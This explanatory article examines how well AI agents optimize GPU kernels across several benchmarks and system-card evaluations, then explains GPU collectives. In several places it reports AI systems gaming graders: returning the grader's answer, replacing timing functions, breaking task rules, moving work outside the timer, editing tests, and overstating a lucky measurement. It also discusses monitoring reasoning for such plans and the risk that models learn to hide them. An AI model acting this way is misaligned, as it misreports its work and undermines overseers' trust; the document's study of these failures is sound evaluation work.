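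Publishing the code and transcripts lets many more people check for exploits. Outsiders found the flaw in Sakana's results this way, and Hari and colleagues could review the same archive a year later. Transcripts are useful because o3 often described its exploits openly. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR built a classifier to look for plans to exploit the grader in the model's private reasoning on 2,752 queries. METR then read the 15 highest-scoring cases and confirmed that the classifier had identified reasoning about reward hacking.

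This openness may not last if developers penalize models whenever a monitor catches them. METR warns that such training could teach a model to exploit graders more subtly and to leave its plans out of its reasoning. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the grader and fixing them, so that the exploit no longer earns a reward.

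## How good are agents at single-GPU kernels now?

The original KernelBench experiments cost less than $1 per task and gave the models little help. In February 2025, METR measured what the same generation of models could do with better elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing budget that bring out a model's ability. It spent up to about $35 per task on an agent that could test its kernels and keep improving them. When METR took the best kernel for each task from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the average speedup was 1.81, compared with 1.05 by the same measure for the best kernels from the original experiments.

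### METR's study

METR first removed 45 of the 250 scored tasks. Some had outputs between −0.01 and 0.01, so close to zero that rounding errors would dominate them. Others were unrealistically easy because their output was nearly the same for any random input or nearly uniform throughout.

METR then added 14 harder tasks from models that were current in January 2025. Five came from DeepSeek-V3, three from the video generator Hunyuan Video, three from state-space models (an alternative to the Transformer), two from Llama and one from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. It scaled the tasks down to fit on one H100.

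The agent ran eight attempts in parallel. Whenever one finished, the agent started another from either a finished kernel or the reference program, chosen based on their speedups. Most models had 300 attempts per task, but o1, which cost eight times as much, had only 40. Afterwards, METR threw out 17 kernels that used extra CUDA streams, because it couldn't time them reliably.

OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out too late for the original experiments, reached a speedup of 1.81x on its own. The best kernels from all the models together averaged 2.01x. They sped up 93% of the tasks by more than 5%, and the largest speedup was 30x. Speedups were still growing after 200 to 300 attempts, so more attempts would probably have raised them further.

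METR calculates that optimizing a task with o3-mini pays for itself after an average of 27 hours of computing on an H100. At a speedup of 1.81, 27 hours of work takes about 15, which saves 12 hours of GPU time. Human kernel engineers often cost thousands of dollars per kernel, so hiring them makes sense only for programs that run much longer. Agents could therefore help projects that spend only hundreds of dollars on computing, too little to justify hiring an engineer.

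METR nevertheless said its agents could not automate kernel engineering. It estimated that a leading AI company spends about five engineer-years optimizing inference for each model architecture, roughly 100,000 times the resources METR's agents used. The agents never wrote anything as original as FlashAttention-2, an improved version of the attention kernel, and they failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints. In real use, a kernel also has to speed up the complete model and keep training stable. Without human results on the same tasks, it was hard to judge how good a speedup of 1.81 was.

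METR thought it unlikely that a similar agent could ever write kernels as sophisticated as FlashAttention-2, partly because the models could produce only a limited amount of text at once and the agent managed long contexts poorly. Agents in 2026 can work on one kernel for hundreds of turns, so that forecast is little evidence of what they can do.

### A simpler language for agents

An agent's results also depend on the language it writes kernels in. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA compared agents that wrote low-level code with agents that used µCUTLASS, a compact language built on NVIDIA's CUTLASS library. CUTLASS provides very fast matrix multiplication and convolution, but it has hundreds of settings and requires long, intricate C++ code. In µCUTLASS, the agent makes only the choices that matter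 most for speed, such as the tile size, the number format and which operations to fuse. A compiler then generates the C++ and rejects invalid combinations before they reach the GPU. The grammar is about 170 lines, short enough to include in a prompt, and most kernels need only 10 to 20 lines.

The researchers also gave some agents speed-of-light guidance. These agents used an estimate of each task's speed-of-light bound to rank their ideas before writing code. The table shows geometric mean speedups over PyTorch on the 59 KernelBench tasks, excluding attempts that failed the integrity checks. All agents ran on an H100 and had the same budget, equivalent to 40 attempts per task.

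| Model | Low-level code | µCUTLASS | µCUTLASS and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.40 | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 1.69 | 2.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.04 | 2.85 | about 2.65 |

When GPT-5-mini wrote low-level code, it produced a correct kernel for 52 of the 59 tasks, but only 13 were faster than PyTorch and 29 took more than twice as long. Its main problem was slow code, as it was for the models of early 2025. Guidance alone raised its average only to 0.56, because knowing how much faster a kernel could be helps little if the model can't write the faster version. With both the language and the guidance, it did better than GPT-5 did with low-level code, at a fifth of the token cost.

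The model is the same across each row, so the rise from 0.40 to 1.56 comes entirely from the software around it. A test using only low-level code would have suggested that GPT-5-mini makes programs slower. The higher score also depends on a compiler built by NVIDIA, which now handles much of the difficult work. µCUTLASS covers only certain families of operations, so an agent would have to go back to writing low-level code for a new kind of computation.

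GPT-5.2 gained the least from the language and nothing from adding guidance to it. Hari and colleagues suspect the model already plans well enough by itself. The speedups in the table may also come partly from lower precision, since the tasks supply 32-bit numbers but a kernel could do its arithmetic in 16 bits.

### How close do agents get to the hardware limit?

Several newer benchmarks compare kernels with the hardware limit instead of with PyTorch. Lin and colleagues released one of them, SOL-ExecBench, in March 2026. Of its 235 tasks, 94 are single operations, 82 are blocks of several operations, 33 use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and 26 are inference kernels from FlashInfer-Bench. All run on NVIDIA's B200.

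Lin and colleagues had teams of agents work on every task in rounds. In each new round, agents could see and build on all the valid kernels so far. The median score of the best kernels was 0.732, on a scale where 0.5 meant matching the PyTorch reference and 1 meant reaching the speed-of-light bound. The median was lowest for single operations, at 0.688, and highest for the inference kernels, at 0.789.

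Rearranging the formula shows that a kernel scoring 0.732 removed about 63% of the time that PyTorch spent above the hardware bound. If the bound is 50 microseconds and PyTorch takes 100, the kernel takes about 68. If PyTorch takes 1,000 microseconds, the kernel takes about 398, which is a speedup of 2.5 but still about eight times the bound.

These agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so agents with a free choice of tools might get closer to the bound. The tested agents' kernels then became the benchmark's baseline, so later scores are not comparable with theirs.

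The grader rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Of these, 259 computed in lower precision than the task allowed and converted the result back, another 134 replaced the timing functions, and 100 hid work on extra streams.

*KernelBench-Hard* (Arledge, 2026) is an independent benchmark that is much smaller but more transparent. It started with seven problems on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU of the same generation as the B200. The problems include attention for a language model generating text, a mixture-of-experts layer (in which each token uses only part of the network), and matrix multiplication with 4-bit weights. The score is the share of the GPU's peak arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth that a correct kernel achieves. Arledge publishes 84 agent transcripts with the winning kernels and notes on suspected exploits, so anyone can check how an agent got its score.

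Even so, agents can score well on two of the seven problems without doing the work specified. One is a matrix multiplication in 8-bit numbers, but an agent can convert the numbers to 16 bits and still reach 80% to 90% of the peak. The other is a softmax with Kahan summation, which tracks the rounding error in each addition and corrects for it. A kernel that leaves out the correction runs about twice as fast and still passes the test, because the inputs aren't extreme enough to expose the error. With so few problems, two flawed ones can easily change the ranking of the models.

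In a companion track, agents write megakernels, which fuse an entire computation into a single launch. Claude Fable 5 produced the first genuine one, which ran 18.7 times as fast as the reference program. This is impressive engineering, but the speedup doesn't show how close the kernel came to the hardware limit.

### Kernels that companies already run

KernelBench counts every task equally, but a company gains most from speeding up the few operations that take up most of its GPUs' time. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) therefore introduces Atrex-Bench, which weights each operation by its share of GPU time. Its 30 operations, with 440 combinations of input sizes, come from workloads recorded on inference clusters at Alibaba with more than 10,000 accelerators. One attention operation has 36% of the weight, and the top five have 64%.

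The main experiment ran on a non-NVIDIA accelerator that the researchers call XPU-A. Agents had to write in FlyDSL, an AMD kernel language that was almost absent from the models' training data, so the test also measures how well agents learn an unfamiliar language. The last column shows the weighted share of the hardware limit that the kernels reached. The two speed columns show medians over the operations for which a model had correct kernels.

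| Model | Correct | Speed relative to torch.compile | Speed relative to production kernels | Share of hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 2.29 | 0.99 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 3.06 | 0.85 | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 1.10 | 0.19 | 4.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5% | 0.94 | 0.33 | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3% | 0.63 | 0.12 | 1.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.5% |

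Opus 4.7 did best against the production kernels, but GPT-5.5 reached almost twice as much of the hardware limit. Much of the difference comes from how the operations are weighted. Opus 4.7 typically reached 21% of the limit on operations limited by memory but only 0.9% on those limited by arithmetic, where GPT-5.5 reached 7.4%. The most heavily weighted operations, attention and mixture-of-experts layers, are mostly limited by arithmetic. To run them fast, a kernel has to keep the matrix units constantly supplied with data, which is harder than reading memory efficiently.

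The correctness figures also overstate some models' skill. Qwen3.7-Max passed 85% of the tests, but its programs spent only 44% of their running time in FlyDSL code and the rest in PyTorch or the vendor's ready-made kernels.

The best score, 10.7%, is low, but production kernels also fall short of the limit. On one attention task, the production kernel reached about 36% of it. On a small text-generation task, Opus 4.7's kernel reached 0.23% of the limit and ran at 0.71 times the speed of the production kernel, which implies that the production kernel reached only about 0.3%. Most of the time in such small computations goes to overhead that the limit doesn't include. The comparison with production kernels is therefore more useful to a company deciding whether to replace its own, and Opus 4.7 came close to matching them.

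With better support, agents wrote faster kernels than the production ones in a small follow-up experiment. Yang and colleagues built an agent that profiles its kernel, looks for advice in a library of 298 example kernels and 244 documents, makes one kind of change, and measures the result. When it gets stuck, a new agent takes over without some of the notes on earlier attempts, so that it doesn't follow the same reasoning. The table shows speeds relative to the production kernel before and after this support was added.

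| Operation | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layer | 0.04 → 1.31 | 0.03 → 1.20 |
| Attention over a long input | 0.78 → 1.17 | 0.17 → 1.11 |
| Attention during text generation | 0.71 → 1.27 | 0.10 → 1.06 |

For the recurrent layer, both models had originally fallen back on PyTorch. The new agent found a closely related FlyDSL kernel in the library and adapted it, and Qwen's running time fell from 2.8 milliseconds to 79 microseconds. Engineers also adapt existing kernels, but that is a different skill from inventing one. The evidence is also thin, with one input size per operation and a single timed run for each result. A second measurement could easily erase a 6% lead, but not a 35-fold improvement.

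### Turning an expert's design into code

The newest models have gone further, at least on average. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 26 tasks with 85 workloads, where a workload is a task with particular input sizes. The tasks come from expert-written software, including FlashAttention and the inference systems vLLM and SGLang. Each agent wrote Triton kernels for NVIDIA's B200 and had 350 turns per task, with tools for testing and profiling. A few tasks involve communication between GPUs, so the averages are not purely single-GPU results.

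Every agent did each task twice, once with only the task description and once with an explanation of the expert's design, but not the expert's code. One task comes from Muon, an optimizer that adjusts a network's weights during training. Muon applies five successive updates to large matrices, for example 4,096 by 11,008. The PyTorch reference uses the large matrix in two multiplications per update, or ten in total. The expert's design does most of its computation on smaller 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and needs only four multiplications with the large one. The explanation covers this idea, where to keep the intermediate results, and which low-level techniques make the kernel fast.

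The scores are speeds relative to the first correct kernels that Claude Fable 5 wrote without guidance. An incorrect kernel counts as 0.5.

| Model | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi-K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |

The experts' own kernels score 2.33. GPT-6-Astra beat them by 15% without guidance and by 43% when it had the experts' designs. Opus 4.8 reached 59% of the experts' speed without guidance and 99% with it. In 2025, METR's agents couldn't even adapt FlashAttention-2 when asked.

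In a separate run, Li and colleagues asked each model to propose a design without writing code, and a language model graded the proposals out of 100. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 72 and GPT-6-Astra 73, but GPT-6-Astra's kernels were twice as fast. This suggests that the newer model is mainly better at carrying out a design, though a language model's grade is only a rough measure. The results of adding the guidance in stages were consistent with this. GPT-6-Astra gained most from the central idea, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 4.8 also gained a good deal from the low-level techniques.

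Some agents' Muon kernels ran faster than the speed-of-light bound without cheating. The bound was based on the arithmetic in the PyTorch reference, and the agents' better algorithm avoids much of it. Such a bound applies to only one way of doing the computation, so an agent may beat it by finding another. When a kernel beats the bound, SOL-ExecBench's score can rise above 1 or turn negative, so Li and colleagues didn't use it.

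The cost remains low. Without guidance, Opus 4.8 used about $632 of tokens on the 26 tasks, or $24 per task, which is within what METR spent in 2025.

### Why the same model can look superhuman or below par

GPT-6-Astra's unguided kernels were 1.15 times as fast as the experts', 2.68 times as fast as Fable 5's first versions, and about 48 times as fast as the PyTorch reference. Reported alone, the PyTorch comparison would make the model look far better than the experts, whose kernels were 42 times as fast as the reference.

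Results for older models vary even more between benchmarks. The table includes KernelBench-Verified, which tested two of them under stricter rules.

| Model | Benchmark | Compared with | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | KernelBench-Verified | PyTorch with TF32 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | D2K-Bench, without guidance | PyTorch reference | about 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | D2K-Bench, without guidance | expert kernels | 0.59 |
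| GPT-5.5 | KernelBench-Verified | PyTorch with TF32 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | Atrex-Bench | torch.compile | 3.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | Atrex-Bench | production kernels | 0.85 |

The first two rows both compare Opus 4.8 with PyTorch, but PyTorch is much harder to beat in the first. Many KernelBench tasks consist largely of matrix multiplication or convolution, where PyTorch relies on expert-tuned libraries. The D2K-Bench tasks come from cases where experts had already found large savings over plain PyTorch. Fable 5's first correct kernels were about 18 times as fast as the reference, before any further tuning.

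The agents also worked under very different conditions. In KernelBench-Verified, Opus 4.8 wrote five kernels per task without running any of them, while in D2K-Bench it could test and profile its code for 350 turns. These two results alone can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of the baseline. Yang and colleagues, however, kept the model, task and baseline the same, and a better process still raised Opus 4.7's result on one operation from 0.04 to 1.31.

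More attempts help only if the agent can learn from them. METR's agents were still improving near their 300th attempt. Hari and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, writing low-level code, almost never found a kernel at least twice as fast as PyTorch, even after 40 attempts. With µCUTLASS and guidance, it found nearly all such kernels within its first ten attempts. Stopping work on a task once its kernel was near the hardware limit or had stopped improving saved 19% to 43% of the tokens and kept at least 95% of the average speedup.

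Even an expert's kernel may leave room for improvement on a particular input. The production kernel in the long attention task was written for inputs of many sizes, but the task's input divided the data into vectors of 72 numbers, a size that fits the chip's matrix units poorly. An agent that had to handle only that size could write a faster kernel without being a better engineer in general. The same advantage may explain part of GPT-6-Astra's lead. In D2K-Bench, one expert implementation has to handle all of a task's workloads, whereas the rules of the Muon task, for example, let an agent write a separate kernel for each listed size.

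## How do agents compare with human experts under a time limit?

D2K-Bench compared agents with software that experts had already finished, so it doesn't show how long either would need. METR and Anthropic have tried to compare agents' results with human performance, either by giving people the same task or by estimating how many hours an expert would need for the same result. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need at least a full working week to match the speedups its models now reach on one kernel task. In a two-hour hiring exercise, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human candidate.

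### What a fair comparison needs

People and agents should start with the same code, tools and knowledge of how the grader works. Readers also need to know how expert the people are. An experienced engineer who has never used Triton may spend the first hours learning it, whereas a language model has usually seen plenty of Triton code in training. Beating that engineer is a much smaller achievement than beating someone who writes Triton kernels professionally.

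Time is harder to equalize, because an agent can make many attempts at once. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, most of the automated results are the best of 30 trials. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding the decisive optimization in any single trial. The chance that at least one of 30 trials finds it is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

A person who works for eight hours gets one trial. Reporting the agent's best result is still reasonable if a user could also run 30 trials and keep the fastest kernel, but then the reported cost should include all 30. When Anthropic assesses whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, it requires the models' cost to be within a factor of five of the human cost. It doesn't report costs for its kernel results.

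Someone also has to read the winning code to check for exploits. In METR's tests, some agents often exploit the grader and people rarely do, so an unchecked comparison favours the agents. Open kernel competitions give every entrant the same task and leaderboard, but Baslak and colleagues found that exploits got past the checks there too. A rank also doesn't show how many hours or attempts an entry took.

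### The prefix sum in RE-Bench

One kernel task in METR's RE-Bench is to write a fast prefix sum in Triton. A prefix sum replaces each number in a list with the sum of that number and all those before it, so 3, 1, 4, 1 becomes 3, 4, 8, 9. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to split across a GPU's thread blocks, because each result depends on all the numbers before it and a GPU is fast only when its blocks can work independently.

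The usual solution is to cut the list into segments. Each block computes the running totals within its segment, then adds the sum of all earlier segments. A simple version uses several kernels and reads the data from main memory more than once. A faster version passes the sums from block to block within a single kernel. This is hard to get right because one block may have to wait for another, and the GPU doesn't guarantee the order in which it runs them.

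METR tests its tasks on people and agents before using them, partly to check that the instructions are clear. On a prefix sum task, o3 submitted a program that returned the grader's own answer. Its apparent speed would have far exceeded any honest human result. METR removes the successful exploits it finds from its reported capability results, but it may miss some.

### Anthropic's kernels task

Anthropic publishes results for its own kernel task in its system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. In May 2025, Anthropic described the task only as an optimization challenge and a proxy for the ability to improve kernels, which it considers a crucial skill for making frontier models more capable. The model receives a slow program, and its score is the speedup. Anthropic has not published the code or named the hardware. The task may not run on a GPU, since two variants were called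 "multicore" and "vec", names that would suit an ordinary processor at least as well.

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic estimated that a speedup of 4 represents about one hour of human work and a speedup of 200 about eight hours. The Opus 4.6 card added a third level, a speedup of 300, for about 40 hours. The table shows the best speedup that each of ten models reached on the unrestricted "hard" version, and the highest level it passed.

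| Model | Announced | Best speedup | Expert hours passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | about 16 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 42 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 73 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 58 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 252 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 190 (427 with experimental software) | 1 (40) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 399 | 40 |
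| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 372 | 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 431 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 449 | 40 |

The trend is clear, but small differences between models mean little because a best-of-30 score depends heavily on one lucky run. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a lower speedup than Opus 4 had reached, and Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 with the standard agent software. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic also reports a mean score above 100, so a typical run was well above the one-hour level, though not necessarily the eight-hour one.

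Running Opus 4.6 with experimental software around the model more than doubled its best speedup, a larger effect than several months of model development. Anthropic concluded that its tools, not the model's ability, had limited the result. Any comparison between a model and an expert therefore depends on how the model is run.

The hours are less well supported than the speedups. Anthropic says experts wrote reference solutions for most tasks in this suite, but in its description of the kernels task it doesn't say how many people tried the task, how experienced they were, or how it arrived at the hours. The 40-hour level also first appeared in the card for the first model that passed it. Anthropic reports no test in which people and Claude worked under the same time limit, so the 40-hour level is best read as an informed guess about how long an expert would take.

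The hours an expert needs don't rise in proportion to the speedup. If the original program takes 1,000 seconds, a speedup of 4 cuts it to 250 seconds, 200 cuts it to 5, and 300 cuts it to 3.3. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need seven extra hours to get from 250 seconds to 5, and another 32 to get from 5 to 3.3. Opus 5's best version would take 2.2 seconds. That is a further cut of a third, the same relative gain as going from 200 to 300, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how long it would take a person. The speedups are this large partly because the original program was so slow, so they can't be compared with speedups over PyTorch.

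Anthropic stopped using the restricted variants, which used the same program but banned certain optimizations, because models broke the rules. The agent software repeatedly prompted the model to consider whether it could do more, and the model often responded by using a banned optimization that the grader failed to reject. By the time of the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic considered these scores a mixture of real skill and willingness to ignore instructions, and it kept only the hard version, which has no such restrictions. Anthropic's automated review of the runs found that Opus 4.6 still consistently broke the constraints in two kernel subtasks.

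### A harder starting point

Another task in the same suite, speeding up code that trains a small language model on a CPU, is closer to training engineering. The expert reference is four times as fast as the original code, a speedup that Anthropic equates with four to eight hours of work. Opus 4 averaged a speedup of 3.0 in May 2025, and Opus 5 reached 69.

These figures depend on how the models are tested as well as on the models themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its virtual machines had been using several types of processor, so scores depended partly on which one a run got. On a fixed configuration, the average for the same Opus 4.7 model rose from 35 to 51. Opus 4.8 averaged only 33 because it typically stopped after one round of further optimization and judged the result good enough, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's. A person paid to work for eight hours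 would usually keep going, so an agent that stops early may look less skilled than it is.

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview got around the timer by moving the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, leaving only a lookup inside it. Anthropic excluded the invalid runs, and people checked every run that set a top score.

In July 2026, Anthropic added a harder version of the task that starts from already optimized code. Mythos 5's average speedup fell from 70x on the original task to 8.4x, and Opus 5's fell from 69x to 14x. These are still large gains, and they are better evidence of skill than a 70x speedup over slow code. The harder version also distinguishes the two models, which had nearly equal speedups on the original.

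### Why Anthropic stopped running the tests

Anthropic designed the suite to rule out a dangerous level of ability. A model that failed the tasks would probably be unable to speed up AI research much. The tests were informative only while models failed them, because a model that passed might still lack other abilities needed to speed up research.

The kernel result helped end that period. In February 2026, Anthropic's most relevant threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 fell short, but called the case for this conclusion more tenuous than for any earlier model, partly because of the 427-fold speedup. It said it would discontinue the suite, but kept publishing some scores until July for comparison. By then, Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two tasks. Anthropic's *System Card*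 (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the company no longer ran the automated tasks.

Anthropic used CoBench, among other evidence, in their place. It built CoBench from problems that its engineers had solved. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and messages from before the solution was known, and has to find the root cause. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. When a training run fails, an engineer's work is much more like finding the cause of a fault in a large codebase than making a known program faster.

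### Two hours on a simulated processor

Anthropic has also published an exercise that it used to hire performance engineers. Candidates rewrite a program to run in fewer clock cycles on a simulated processor. The processor is not a GPU, so the exercise tests optimization in general, and knowing CUDA or a particular NVIDIA chip gives no direct advantage. The simulator counts cycles exactly, which avoids the timing noise that makes real kernels hard to compare.

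Documentation hosted by Mintlify lists the results. The public version starts from a program that processes one value at a time and takes 147,734 cycles. When Anthropic changed the time limit to two hours, it gave candidates a faster program that takes 18,532 cycles. The Claude models also started from this faster program, and the speedups in the table are relative to it.

| Attempt | Cycles | Speedup |
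|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 | 8.6 |
| Best human in two hours | about 1,790 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session | 1,790 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours | 1,579 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many hours | 1,548 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours | 1,487 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved agent software | 1,363 | 13.6 |
| Best human ever | undisclosed | above 13.6 |

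This is the closest to a direct comparison in Anthropic's published results. Claude and the human participants had the same two-hour limit and starting program, and the humans were applying for a job, so they had good reason to try hard. Opus 4.5 matched the best applicant in a casual session. In a structured two-hour session, its program needed 12% fewer cycles than the best applicant's. The documentation doesn't give the number of applicants or of Claude's attempts, so it's unclear how exceptional the best applicant's result or Claude's results were.

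Increasing Opus 4.5's time from two hours to 11.5 reduced its cycle count by only 6%. Better agent software then reduced it by another 8%. The best human result is "substantially better" still, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed the number. The documentation also doesn't include how long that person took.

These results are also old for this field. On the kernels task, the best speedup rose from 252× for Opus 4.5 to 449× for Opus 5 within eight months. Opus 4.5 did not beat the human record in the hiring exercise, but that is weak evidence that models released since then would not.

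Anthropic invited the public to submit solutions that beat 1,487 cycles, Opus 4.5's best result when it launched. On the first day, every submission below 1,300 cycles was invalid because language models had changed the tests to make the problem easier. Some entrants may not have known this, so a human name on a result doesn't guarantee that a person wrote or checked the code. Entrants now have to show that the test files are unchanged.

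### Is this expert-level skill?

There is a good case that beating human experts under a time limit is evidence of engineering skill. Anthropic used the hiring exercise to choose performance engineers, so a model that beats the best two-hour result has passed the same test as the people the company hired. The kernels task also supports this, even if the true figure for its hardest level is 20 hours instead of 40. GPT-6-Astra's results on D2K-Bench are harder to dismiss, because they compare it with expert kernels for real GPUs, and a two-hour limit can't have held those experts back.

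Sceptics reply that short tasks with instant scores favour agents. An agent can write a new version in a minute, measure it, and try again without getting tired. This speed matters most when the time limit is short. A person may spend the first hour reading the code and learning how the machine works, which pays off only later. With more time, experts can also discard a promising approach and redesign the program, while an agent may keep making small improvements to its existing version.

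One of Anthropic's examples fits this description. After Mythos Preview had finished optimizing a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated the same code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded a new best of 7.473 microseconds, even though it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. The apparent 1.4% gain was not real. But a single case can't show how most agents use their time, and METR's agents in 2025 were still finding better kernels after hundreds of attempts.

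METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, included in Anthropic's September card, supports part of the sceptical reply. METR found the model especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous score and plenty of objective feedback, such as a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better on this task than Fable 5 and Opus 5, although METR thinks Anthropic may have trained its models on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on the two tests that needed the most judgment, open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR suspects that much of AI research gives slower, scarcer and more expensive feedback than the tests do, and so depends more on foresight.

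METR's assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores and an interview with an employee, and METR ran only a few tests itself. Anthropic's view is that its models are not close to replacing its engineers, but the company would face additional obligations if it decided otherwise. Still, its staff use the models every day, and in surveys on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview they named week-long, ambiguous projects as a persistent weakness.

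The sceptics' objection that agents do well because feedback is fast applies less to kernel work itself. A human kernel engineer also compiles, measures and revises, and usually knows within minutes whether a change has helped, so any advantage agents get from fast feedback should carry over to the real job.

The objection is much stronger for the rest of training systems engineering, where a test may occupy a whole cluster for hours and the measurements can be ambiguous. While writing a tutorial on adapting GPU optimizations to another chip, Mythos Preview reported that a training run had finished and processed all of its planned data. When the user doubted this, the model checked again and found that it had mistaken the run's target for its progress, and that the loss, which measures the network's error, was still too high for a finished run.

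## What does communication between GPUs add to performance engineering?

Nearly all the results so far come from programs that run on one processor. The GPUs in a large training run also exchange data throughout every step. The time this takes depends on the links between the GPUs, how engineers split the model, and whether the GPUs can keep computing while data is being transferred.

A server, or node, often holds eight GPUs joined by fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and a slower network connects the nodes. Each GPU usually has its own controlling process, called a rank. Ranks communicate mostly through joint operations called collectives, and NCCL is NVIDIA's standard library for these.

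### Four collectives and where training needs them

Suppose four GPUs each hold four numbers. The table shows what they hold after three different collectives, following the definitions in NVIDIA's *Collective Operations*.

| GPU | Starts with | After all-reduce | After reduce-scatter | After all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111 | 1, 10, 100, 1000 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 2222 | 2, 20, 200, 2000 |
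| 2 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 3333 | 3, 30, 300, 3000 |
| 3 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 4444 | 4, 40, 400, 4000 |

All-reduce adds up the numbers in each position and gives every GPU all the sums. Reduce-scatter computes the same sums but gives each GPU only one of them. In all-to-all, each GPU sends a different number to every other GPU, and nothing is added. A fourth collective, all-gather, takes one piece from each GPU and gives every GPU the full set. Running all-gather on the reduce-scatter column therefore produces the all-reduce column.

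The way engineers have split the model determines which of these a training run needs. The table draws on AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* and *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which describes ByteDance's system for training mixture-of-experts models.

| Way of splitting | What each GPU holds | What the GPUs exchange | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | the whole model, part of the data | gradients | all-reduce |
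| Data, with the model's parameters divided up | part of the parameters | parameters, then gradients | all-gather, then reduce-scatter |
| Tensor | part of every layer | partial results of each layer | all-reduce, or all-gather and reduce-scatter |
| Pipeline | some of the layers | activations and their gradients | direct send and receive |
| Expert | some of the experts | tokens | all-to-all, before and after the experts |
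| Sequence | part of every text | activations | all-gather and reduce-scatter, or all-to-all around attention |

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use a model's dimensions to estimate the size of the data that GPUs exchange. The size of the gradients is the number of parameters times the bytes per number, so 500 million parameters in a 16-bit format produce 1 GB. The size of the activations passed between layers is the product of the batch size, the text length, the model's width and the bytes per number. For one text of 8,192 tokens and a width of 4,096, that is 67 MB in the same format.

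Although 67 MB is much less than 1 GB, tensor parallelism sends it far more often. It needs four all-reduces per layer, so a 60-layer model would need 240 for that one text, totaling 16 GB. In *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu et al., 2025), tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of the traffic measured for models of 39 to 145 billion parameters that combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. Its all-reduces are also hard to overlap with computation, because the next computation usually needs their result.

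### How long does an all-reduce take?

A common method arranges the GPUs in a ring, where each one sends only to the next. In the four-GPU example, GPU 0 sends its 1 to GPU 1, which adds 10 and sends 11 to GPU 2. GPU 2 adds 100 and sends 111 to GPU 3, which adds 1000 to finish the sum. The other three sums start at the other GPUs and travel around the ring at the same time, so every link is always busy. After three steps, each GPU has one finished sum, and three more steps pass the finished sums to every GPU. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces this pattern through NCCL's code.

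With $n$ GPUs, the ring takes $2(n-1)$ steps. Each step moves $1/n$ of the data, which has a total size of $S$ bytes, over a link with bandwidth $B$. If starting each step also takes a fixed time $\alpha$, called latency, the total is

$$t \approx 2(n-1)\,\alpha + \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\cdot\frac{S}{B}$$

For 1 GB and eight GPUs, the second term is 1.75 GB divided by the bandwidth. Inside a node of H100s, NVLink's advertised speed is 450 GB/s in each direction, so the transfer takes about 3.9 milliseconds. If each GPU is in a different node with a 400-gigabit network link (50 GB/s), the transfer takes 35 milliseconds.

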